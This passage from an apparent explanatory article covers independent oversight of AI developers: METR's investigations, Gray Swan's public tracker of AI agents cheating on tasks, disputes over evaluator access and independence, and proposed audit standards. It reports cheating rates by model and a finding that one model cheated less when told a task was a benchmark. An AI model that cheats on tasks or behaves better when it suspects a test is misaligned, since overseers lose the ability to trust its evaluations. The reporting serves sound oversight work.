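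METR has since called for independent investigations into why such incidents happen, including whether a particular training run reinforced the behaviour, and into whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Some critics want investigators to have powers like those of American air-crash investigators, so that a company could not set the terms of the investigation.

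### How often AI agents cheat

Evaluators outside a company can put competitors through the same test, which embedded evaluators rarely do. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI agents behave in its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which agents cheated on their tasks varied widely.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
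|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Developers' own reports would probably not have revealed these differences. Each developer designs its own tests and mostly compares a new model with its predecessors, so the cheating rates in different companies' system cards aren't comparable. The companies with the worst results may also report the least, as xAI's low grade for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index suggests. The gap between Google's two models is larger than the gap between most companies, so a developer's general reputation is a poor guide to a particular model.

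Small differences in the ranking deserve less weight. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Claude's 4.1% could therefore come from one serious weakness or from a slight tendency to cheat in all of them. The scores also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told that a task was a benchmark, so a model that recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests might look safer there than it is in use.

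Gray Swan, a security company, may benefit when customers worry about AI agents. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. This does not show that the connection affected the results, but a ranking with OpenAI in first place would be more convincing if an independent group reproduced it.

### Access that a developer can refuse

Developers choose their evaluators. In September 2026, five weeks before it announced METR's new access, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI institute test its latest model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that the decision led to fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models. When a developer declines, the public doesn't get findings like the weakness the institute's testers found in one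 of OpenAI's filters.

The companies that most need scrutiny may be the least likely to accept it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but xAI did not take part.

An evaluator that needs an invitation also has a reason to be tactful. METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report that the investigators knew harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

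Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot serve as that check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks, but those supervisors get their authority from the law.

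METR's record partly answers this question. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, Anthropic then gave it more access, and in November METR disclosed the extent of the redactions. So METR has not lost access because of its criticism so far. But in both reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody knows how either would behave if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

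### Proposals for audits and a standards body

A group of more than forty researchers proposed a more formal system in January 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims, and to judge their practices against the companies' own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves:

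- **Level 1** matches the best practice at the time of the proposal. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI in general.
- **Level 2** requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and covers the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
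- **Level 3** would take still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to Level 2 in depth, but METR's November reports covered only the automation of AI research. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look more like Level 1, because Transluce will mainly review tests that OpenAI selected.

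To keep auditors independent, the proposal would also require them to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor, a practice that would distort results much as publishing only the best of five tests would. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

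To enforce all this, they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published a more modest standard, a set of minimum operating conditions for evaluations, which Transluce will use to describe the terms it worked under at OpenAI.

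Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might gain business from mandatory audits but would also face stricter rules. Auditors will need some standard to measure companies against when Illinois begins requiring independent audits in 2028.

Cotra's objection that the science is too young for such checks also applies to audit standards. Accountants can check a company's revenue because they agree on what revenue is, but evaluators have no such agreement about the risk of losing control of AI. A standard written now could require every auditor to rely on the same weak tests. Cotra's alternative is to publish more of the evidence first, but Anthropic's redactions prevented that in November.
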